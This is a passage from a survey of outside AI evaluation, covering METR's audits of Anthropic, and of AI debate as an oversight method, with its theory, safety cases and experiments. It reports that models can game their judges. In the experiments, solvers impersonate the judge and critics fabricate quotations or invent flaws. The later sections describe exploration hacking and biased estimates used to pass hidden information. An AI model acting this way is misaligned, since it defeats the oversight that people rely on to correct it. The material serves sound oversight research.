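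METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are closer to audits. In these reports, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the risk that AI could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of a small sample of staff and had counted a missing answer as negative. METR based its conclusion partly on its own tests of the model. If it had asked only whether Anthropic's conclusion was right, it could have ignored the poor evidence.

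A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies make no structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. Without such claims, an evaluator has to decide both what evidence would be good enough and whether the company has it.

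The developer's control over publication has varied. METR withheld some details from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, a METR employee, wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. The terms for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic made no redactions. Such a veto makes a series of favorable reviews hard to interpret, because readers may never hear about an unfavorable one that the company blocked.

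### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

Anthropic gave METR much broader access for a study of how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training measurements and other internal data, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Because one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, METR disclosed the offer and had a colleague review that person's work.

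For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR chose its own methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact any nonpublic information. According to the report, METR could tell readers that Anthropic had used this right and whether the findings depended heavily on the missing information.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Part of the evidence is public. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

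Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic told METR it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

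Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a recipe for faster research would be valuable to its rivals and could worsen the risk that METR was studying. But a company could give the same reason for hiding an embarrassing result. METR's right to disclose the redactions offers some protection, because readers at least know how much they are taking on trust, but they still cannot check the central estimate.

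METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which described the acceleration in more detail. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

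The public wording contained nothing fabricated and was arguably accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. Only someone who had seen the private version could have pointed this out.

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

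METR's approach would be less reliable against fabrication. Its staff worked from records and interviews that Anthropic provided, and they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. They could notice when a public claim did not match a private file, but would have had more trouble detecting a false file. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer who tried to game the review.

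Anthropic could also narrow the study while it was under way. The plan included a check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR had reached any conclusion.

Critics also question METR's independence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing its small staff, its lack of authority and its employees' social ties to people at AI companies, which METR itself discloses. METR relies on donations rather than fees from Anthropic, and raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. But it depends on companies for access, and has noted that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect how much access they give it in future. The Gujarat auditors had a similar reason to please their clients, although they stood to lose money rather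 than access.

### Legal protection for outsiders

Researchers without a contract don't need a developer's approval to publish, but they have less protection if the developer objects to their tests. Many companies' terms of service forbid some tests that would reveal flaws, and a company can close a researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers make two commitments. Under a *legal safe harbor*, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a *technical safe harbor*, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts for this work. To keep bad actors from claiming these protections, a university or other independent body could approve researchers in advance, or someone outside the company could review disputed suspensions. More than 350 people signed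 an open letter in support. In 2025 Longpre and a larger group also proposed standard flaw reports and a way to send them to every affected developer, since different companies' models often share a flaw.

These promises would make it safer to report what a released model does. But they would not give anyone access to internal records, so even an outsider with full legal protection could not have compared Anthropic's two versions of the August report.

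### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that every leading AI company give outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR staff had begun to receive this access. Six of them got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still require some redactions.

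Evaluators who work inside a company all year should notice a missing file or an inconsistent story more easily than visitors who see only what they request. But they may also become friends with the people they are checking. SE Gyges rejects the comparison with government bank supervisors, because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

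Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better, and that the field has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation. A pooled fund would resemble the central payments in Gujarat. Reproducing the rest of that system would require someone other than the developer to assign the evaluators, and a second team with enough access to repeat part of their work.

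Government could also receive evidence that a company does not want its competitors to see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read METR's full report. Officials could then check, without publishing the redacted evidence, whether it supports METR's conclusions. They would need technical staff who could understand the evidence and keep it secret.

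## AI debate: how the protocol makes the opponent responsible for errors

Outside evaluators can read only a small part of the work a company's AI systems produce. In debate, a second AI system that can read all of that work searches it for errors. The human judge then has to settle only the points where the two systems disagree.

### The rules of the game

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the two debaters take turns making statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks a winner, for example by deciding who "said the most useful true thing". One debater's win is the other's loss, so they can't both gain by going easy on each other.

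Unlike opposing lawyers, the debaters choose which answer to defend, and they may choose the same one. A debater can win by refuting a single point, however many others the opponent made, which keeps debates short. If debater A's answer rests on a hundred claims, debater B attacks the one that seems weakest. The judge can treat the result as evidence about the other ninety-nine, because a capable opponent would have attacked a weaker claim if there were one.

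Irving and colleagues' central premise is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They treat whether this holds in a given setting as an empirical question. Where it does hold, a model that trains by debating copies of itself should learn that honest answers win.

The judge does not search for errors independently. If A invents a fact and B doesn't challenge it, the claim stands, much as it would under forfeiture in court. B has a stronger incentive to object than a peer reviewer does, since exposing one falsehood can win the whole game. But this incentive doesn't help if B makes the same mistake. Irving and colleagues suggest using copies of one model to keep the debaters evenly matched, and a citation that one copy invents may look just as plausible to the other.

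During training, B can also lose its ability to catch lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and then forget how to point out lies. One could then start lying again and win for a while. As in the inspection game, checking declines when there is little left to find. Training against earlier versions of the opponents sometimes prevents the cycle.

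### Finding one wrong step in a million

The theory of debate is clearest for a computation, where every step is either right or wrong. Suppose A says that a program outputs "yes" after 1,048,576 steps, and B disputes this. The judge has time to check one step but not all of them.

A first states what the computer's memory contained at the midpoint, after 524,288 steps. If the final result is false, either A's midpoint is wrong or the program could not have gone from that midpoint to A's result. B says which half contains the error. A then states what the memory contained at the midpoint of that half, and B chooses again. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds only one of the 1,048,576 (2^20) steps remains. The judge checks whether that step follows the program's rules.

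If A has told the truth throughout, B cannot win by raising a false alarm, because the last step will be correct whichever halves B chose. But if A is wrong and B picks the wrong half even once, the judge may check a correct step and award A the win. An honest B can avoid this by running the program itself.

This method is older than AI debate. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013) let a weak computer hand a task to several untrusted servers and get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. As with halving, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. They built a prototype for Windows programs and tested it on commercial cloud servers. Optimistic rollups settle disputes in a similar way. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends the idea from checking a computation to assessing the quality of an AI model whose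 workings the judge cannot see.

Halving also works on some questions that would take far too long to answer step by step. If A states how many prime numbers there are below an enormous number, B can dispute the count for the lower or upper half of the range, then for half of that, and so on until only one number is left. The judge adds up the counts along the way and tests that one number. Irving and colleagues show that, with perfect play, a judge with limited time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this an analogy because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

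### Writing everything out

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a rule that favors honesty in theory is not much use if the honest debater can't carry it out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem would take, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

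In one of these protocols, A writes out every step of the computation, and B names one step it claims is wrong. The judge checks only that step, reading the few earlier entries it depends on. This replaces the 20 rounds of halving with a single objection.

The protocol belongs to a family of debate protocols that allow *cross-examination*, in which the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. With a language model, this means running a second copy or removing the earlier messages from the model's input. A dishonest debater then has to keep its answers consistent without knowing what its other copies have said. The judge can also read selected parts of what A wrote instead of all of it, which matters when A has written a million steps.

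For a computation of T steps, each honest debater does work roughly proportional to T. The judge's time depends on the length of one question to a human and on the logarithm of T. The number of human judgments stays the same as T grows. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training a model to write contracts, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A human rater would read a small, fixed number of sentences instead of the whole contract.

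These requirements apply when a human would always give the same answer to the same question. When people disagree on a question, A has to predict the share who would say yes. Suppose a researcher asks A to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn, and A excludes a study because it estimates a 75 percent chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, human raters look at the study, and A wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

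This version also assumes that if the raters' answers shift slightly, the probability of the final result shifts by at most K times as much. The number of human judgments needed grows with the square of K and does not depend on the length of the computation. Even if K were 1, the formula in the published protocol would require about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step. Proofs like this are rarely optimized for the smallest possible number, so a practical version might need far fewer. The theorem gives a correct claim at least a 60 percent chance of winning and a false one at most 40 percent, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

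The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, that those judgments are right, and that A can write an argument a person could check in full, given enough time. After training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues would keep running the debate but without human judges. People would trust A's output unless B pointed out a flaw, so B's silence would lead them to accept it without checking it themselves.

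### Errors that neither debater can find

A's full argument can be too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this can happen even when the AI's reasoning is short, because a person would need many more steps to follow it. A then has to break its claim into subclaims, and the debaters pursue only one in detail. This restores the efficiency of halving, but it also lets A hide an error where B cannot find it.

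In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments* and had no solution.

For example, suppose x is the product of two very large primes, but A claims that x is prime. A divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to show that x is not prime, so they know that one of the ten claims is false. To know which one, B would have to find a factor of x, and RSA encryption depends on that being hard. If B picks the wrong range, A's claim about that range is true and A wins. If B guesses, the chance of choosing correctly is one in ten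 in each round and one in a thousand for all three rounds of a three-round debate.

Here the judge could run the quick test too, but most questions have no such shortcut. The judge also cannot side with B whenever B claims there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest B could say that about any sound argument. A may not know where the error is either, so an honest mistake can be just as hard to expose as a deliberate trick.

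### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a game in which B does not have to find the error. A, the *prover*, breaks its claim into subclaims. B, the *estimator*, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. A must then choose a subclaim whose probability it thinks B got wrong, and say whether B's figure is too high or too low. They debate that subclaim in the same way, and continue until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge. A gains points in proportion to B's error if it named the right direction, and loses points if it named the wrong one.

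In the prime number example, B can say that one of the ten subclaims is certainly false while giving each a 90 percent chance of being true. A does not know which one is false, so it will probably pick a true one. B's estimate for that subclaim is only 10 percentage points off, so A earns little. If A hides the error again in the next round, B's estimate will be off by only about 1 point. An error that neither side can locate therefore helps B, whereas it helped A in the original game.

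An honest A can still beat a B that assigns false probabilities. A keeps choosing the subclaim on which B is furthest from the truth. Eventually, either B has to switch to accurate estimates that contradict its earlier ones, or a human judgment proves it wrong. The possible reward grows with each round, so A's gain then outweighs its earlier losses.

But B could also defeat some sound arguments by expressing a little doubt about every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be *stable*. If each subclaim has at most a small probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most ρ times that probability of being wrong. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

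A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1 percent doubt about each step can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find it effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favorable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, so ρ is only 4, even with hundreds of studies.

If A can support a true claim only with an unstable argument, the protocol rejects the claim. This makes debate less useful but does not lead the judge to accept a false claim. Many mathematical proofs are unstable in this sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could write such proofs in the language Lean, so that a computer can check them, and use debate for less exact questions.

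The guarantee has other limits. The computation B needs grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, and for ten subclaims the formula for it includes a factor of about a billion, so A has to divide its claim into a few parts at a time. The proof shows that a suitable B exists, but constructing one by the proof's method requires the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find such a B another way. The guarantee also holds only on average across many questions, so A might still succeed with a false answer to a particular one.

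The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error.

### Spot checks and fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. After A breaks down its claim, B can either show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case A loses immediately, or pick a subclaim for further debate.

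Suppose the debaters agree that a statistical method is justified if a majority of published papers support it, and A says that two thirds do. If there is no majority, A must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counted as supportive. B doesn't need to know which papers A got wrong, because checking a random paper from those A counted as supportive gives B at least a one in four chance of exposing a false claim. Ten such checks would expose at least one about 94 percent of the time.

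If A instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the method, a single error would overturn the majority. B might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let B object that the argument is too fragile, so A has to find better support or lose.

B now works much like an auditor, checking a sample under rules that make any decisive error common enough for B to find by sampling. With each added level of subclaims, B's chance of success falls, but the work of checking everything grows much faster. With three levels and a ρ of 4, B has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim in each debate. If each claim had 99 subclaims, the bottom level would contain almost a million claims.

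The new guarantee holds for every question rather than on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, while in prover-estimator debate B's winning strategy depends on A's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Further progress would therefore require additional knowledge about human judgments, such as how the answers to different questions are related.

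### How little the judge needs to read

Human judges have limited time, so *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates the minimum number of bits, or single yes-or-no entries, that a judge must read to reach the right verdict.

A computation can be described as a network of simple logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. Debater A writes down the output of every gate, and debater B points to a gate that A got wrong. For a network of 1,048,576 gates, the judge reads 20 bits to identify that gate and three more for its two inputs and its output, or 23 bits in total. Doubling the size of the network adds one bit.

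The same approach works for every problem that debate can settle efficiently. The number of bits the judge has to read grows with the logarithm of the question's length. It can't grow more slowly than that if the answer depends on every part of the question.

These figures are a poor guide to how many hours a judge would need. One bit might be an expert's opinion on whether a study is flawed, which could take a day to form. The calculation also assumes that the debaters have unlimited abilities, and it puts no limit on how much A writes. B still has to search all of it, and the judge doesn't read any false entry that B fails to point out.

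### Observations that a debater made up

Some observations cannot be repeated, whereas anyone with enough computing power can repeat a computation. Suppose B says that A invented a temperature reading from a river sensor. Halving can narrow a long dispute to that one number, but only the sensor's record or another source outside A's control can settle it.

The theory assumes that such a source exists. In the 2023 protocols, both debaters and the judge can consult an *oracle*, which answers any question. The oracle mainly represents human judgment, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use it to represent web searches, camera images and sensor readings. The theorems therefore cover an invented observation only if the judge can ask the oracle about it. If A has the only record, B can still point out any conflict between it and known facts, but a careful fabricator will avoid such conflicts.

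Irving and colleagues built a game that shows how much a trusted source helps. Two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each tries to convince a judge who cannot see it. They can say anything, but each can reveal one pixel, which the software guarantees is genuine. If one player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, the other might reply that it is a blade of grass. The first can answer that grass would also be green just above or below that spot. They continue until they disagree about the color of a single pixel, which one of them can reveal. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult.

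A player who knows that the opponent has lied about a pixel can win by revealing that pixel. If the player doesn't, the judge can take this as an admission that the opponent's claim is true. Silence is good evidence because the player has seen the photograph and could easily prove a lie. It would be much weaker evidence about a laboratory measurement that only the opponent witnessed.

A can also cheat when it simulates a process with random events, such as the spread of a disease, by choosing outcomes that are each plausible but extremely unlikely in combination. B would find no single step to object to. In the 2023 protocol, the debaters prevent this by each supplying a random number and combining the two, so neither can control the result. This works for random events inside a simulation, but not for claims about what happened in the world.

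A debate can mislead even if it contains no false statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* shows that a debater can bias its estimates by an amount too small to make it lose, and so convey information about something the judge did not ask about. Each statement has a small effect, but the effects can add up over many rounds. Its opponent has no reason to object if the bias does not affect who wins.

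### Can evidence stay hidden from the opponent?

B can check A's records only if it can see them, but they may be confidential, such as medical files or trade secrets. A *zero-knowledge* proof would avoid this conflict by convincing B that A's claim is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs exist for many ordinary computations, including some checks on private AI models.

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proves that these methods cannot, in general, work when the answer depends on an outside source such as a doctor or a laboratory, even if the judge spends far longer on the check than the original computation took.

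Suppose A says it has designed a molecule that passes a series of laboratory tests, but wants to keep the structure secret. If A is dishonest, it could pick any molecule, make up passing results, and otherwise behave exactly as an honest A would. The judge can detect this only by asking the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure. Any check that reliably catches made-up results therefore also reveals the structure.

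Adding an opponent does not solve the problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, that debater generally has no reliable way to prove the claim without letting the opponent and the judge work out the secret.

Chiesa and colleagues offer a way around this result. If the laboratory digitally signs each test result, A can prove that it has genuine signed results for some molecule without revealing which one. The proof is quick to check and doesn't need an honest opponent. But everyone has to trust the laboratory, which sees the secret and must sign only real results. The signature is much weaker evidence if the laboratory belongs to A's developer. A company that wanted to withhold confidential data from its evaluators would have the same problem, because it could sign false records as easily as true ones.

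### What a safety case would have to defend

Some AI companies have promised to produce *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. The paper considers a slightly superhuman AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage the work, for example by producing false results.

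One copy of the system answers the developers' questions but cannot run code. Another runs experiments in a data center with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data center. The company has trained the system through debate and continues to do so while using it. To argue that this arrangement is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

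1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. At that point, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the system is in use.
4. Errors at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The first claim fails if a model deliberately avoids trying certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them, which Buhl and colleagues call *exploration hacking*. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning of it. This is especially dangerous in a system that relies on objections, because the judge could not tell whether B had no objection or was withholding one. One possible test is to keep A unchanged and train B further to beat it. If A's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that A was not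 holding back in training. Buhl and colleagues list other ideas but say that nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably.

The second claim depends on a protocol that prevents obfuscated arguments. Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, and the corrected theorem and the October 2026 protocol have since strengthened the case for this part. But the claim also requires human judgments reliable enough to reward correct answers. Irving and colleagues had already warned that people tend to accept poorly reasoned arguments when they agree with the conclusions. If judges make the same mistake consistently, training will teach both debaters to exploit it or at least not to challenge it.

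The third claim requires debates to continue after the system goes into use. Each answer and action would go through a debate, and the company would retrain the system at regular intervals. This is more demanding than the original proposal, in which a trained system could give its answer without a debate.

The fourth claim limits where this approach can work. An occasional false result in a research project may waste a few weeks, and researchers may find it when they try to build on it. But if one fabricated result could lead to a disaster, a low average error rate would not be enough. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict the argument to settings where a small number of bad decisions can do only limited damage. Even there, they did not think in 2025 that anyone could yet make a strong case.

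## AI debate in experiments: what critics catch and whether judges act on it

The safety case for debate assumes that an AI critic will find errors and that the judge will recognize a correct objection. Researchers have tested both assumptions, usually with questions whose answers they already knew, so they could count how often the judge was right. Most of these experiments are about wrong answers, and only a few involve fabricated evidence, mainly invented quotations.

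### Software that checks quotations

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about science fiction stories. As in Michael and colleagues' experiment, only the debaters could read the stories. Each question came with the right answer and a tempting wrong one. One copy of a model argued for the right answer and another copy of the same model argued for the wrong one. After three rounds, the judge picked an answer.

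Debaters could mark passages as quotations from the story. A program labeled each one verified if it matched the text exactly and unverified if it did not. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotations. The program therefore caught invented quotations before the opponent had to, much as reference-checking software catches invented citations in journals.

The opponent still had to answer everything else, including selective quotations and unquoted claims about events that never happen in the story. To do that, it had to find passages that pointed the other way, and it sometimes failed. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater defending the correct answer had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations.

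Debate still helped considerably, as these accuracy figures show.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This was an advance on the experiment by Michael and colleagues a year earlier, in which debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and having a model choose the one most likely to convince the judge. Verdicts became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were, presumably because a consultant arguing for the wrong answer has no opponent to produce the passage that refutes it.

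Much of debate's success depended on the quotations. In a further test, an AI judge was most accurate when debaters could only quote, less accurate when they could both quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. Khan and colleagues explain that a debater on the wrong side can lie more easily without quotations.

AI judges sometimes believed quotations labelled as unverified, despite their instructions. The researchers also looked for quotations of more than seven words that had nothing in common with the story. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest debater, produced fewer of these than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo did. All three models are now old, so their rates of invention are weak evidence about current models.

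Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater could make up an alternative story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to find out. Their results are therefore evidence for debate combined with a neutral checker, and don't show how well an opponent could expose invented quotations without one.

Debates about the real world have no single text to check against. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They gave the debaters relevant sources and asked for arguments with proper citations. Debaters with real sources have less need to invent any, though they can still misuse the ones they have.

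Sixty-eight people, half of them skeptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, judged claims before and after hearing the arguments. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among skeptics, though the skeptics' result could be due to chance.

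An unopposed consultant did the most damage when arguing for the wrong answer to a judge who started with the right one. In 140 such sessions, only about half of the judges still had the right answer at the end. These figures measure whether judges ended up believing true claims, but not whether anyone noticed a misused or invented source.

### Critics when the judge can see the whole answer

In the story experiments, the debaters gave the judge information as well as criticism. An oversight method also has to work when the judge can see everything but lacks the skill to assess it. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier experiments with such judges found weak benefits or none, and tried to work out when a critic helps.

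The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, and a critic built on the same model agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The baseline was open consultancy, with no critic.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognizes correct answers and incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything would score poorly even if most answers were correct. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see whether the judges had worked through the problems themselves.

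| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Code | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
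| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the range across the three successful pairs is about 7 to 16 points. Most of the benefit came from judges approving wrong answers less often. With a critic, they approved 7 to 10 points fewer wrong answers and rejected correct answers about as often as before. Approving fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because a model rewarded for wrong answers learns to repeat them.

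Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of treating it as testimony. For example, if a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can work through the program with that input. Unsuccessful judges more often summarized what each side had said.

The gpt-oss judge did much less of its own checking once a critic was present. But neither condition was met in the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more, and five pairs are too few to generalize from.

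A single critique gave almost all the benefit. On the three successful pairs, the judge reached the same verdict in 94 to 99 percent of cases whether or not it saw the later rebuttals. Replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit did not come only from running more models.

The critics here mostly erred by approving wrong answers, although AI critics are also known to invent flaws. They were free to agree with the proposer and were not trained to win. Some of their objections exposed errors in an official answer key. Through debates on another set of programming problems, the researchers found tests that did not match the written instructions, and they used these findings to build a corrected version.

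In a June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a less flattering explanation of the gains, concluding that judges were probably often just adopting the critic's verdict. The larger Qwen judge's recall, roughly the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. The gpt-oss judge's recall fell from 0.90 to 0.56. Some of the drop occurred because critics tend to be wrong on harder questions. The high checking rates in the table do not rule out that judges were often adopting the critic's verdict, because those rates cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct.

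The update also added mathematics problems, where debate's apparent benefit depends heavily on the baseline. The gpt-oss judge scored 75.0 out of 100 when it saw only the proposed answer, 74.6 after a full debate and 68.2 after a full consultancy. Debate beat consultancy here only because consultancy lowered the judge's score.

One commenter objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading aid than an adversary, and the researchers accepted that their format was not adversarial. The commenter also objected that macro-F1 could favor debate by penalizing judges who approve most answers. The researchers recalculated the results with a measure that averages accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, and the three original gains remained between 13 and 14 points.

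### Training a critic to win

Training could make a critic much less honest. If it earns a reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, it may learn to invent flaws.

The model that writes the answers has a similar incentive. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, one model produces answers, another judges them, and training reinforces whatever the judge approves. If the judge has a consistent weakness, training will therefore teach the first model *judge hacking*, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of being right.

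Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can prevent this. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as both solver and critic on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the solver's final answer was correct, giving eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favor, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The judge never saw the true answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

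Without a critic, the solver learned to insert remarks that impersonated the judge or an opponent. When training was 30 percent complete, it did this in about 90 percent of cases. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7 percent compared with 72.6 percent without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, and Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, describes the critic as recovering 45 percent of the gap between training with a judge alone and training with the true answers. Avoiding the later decline matters more in practice, because developers who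 lack the true answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and so would not know when to stop training.

These results depended on limiting how much the critic could write. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote much longer critiques, the judge favored them for their length, and the critic won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless designers restrict the players.

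Even with a word limit, the critic stopped following its instructions to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely by the end, because objecting brought it more reward. Some objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others quibbled about the problem's wording, such as whether a number had to be real. The judge worked through the arguments carefully and seldom sided with the quibbles in a majority of its verdicts.

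The researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then began routinely making up direct quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and this easily swayed the judge. The researchers found this through a partly automated reading of transcripts, so there is no exact rate. Since the judge receives both the problem and the solution, a program like the one Khan and colleagues used could flag an invented quotation from either.

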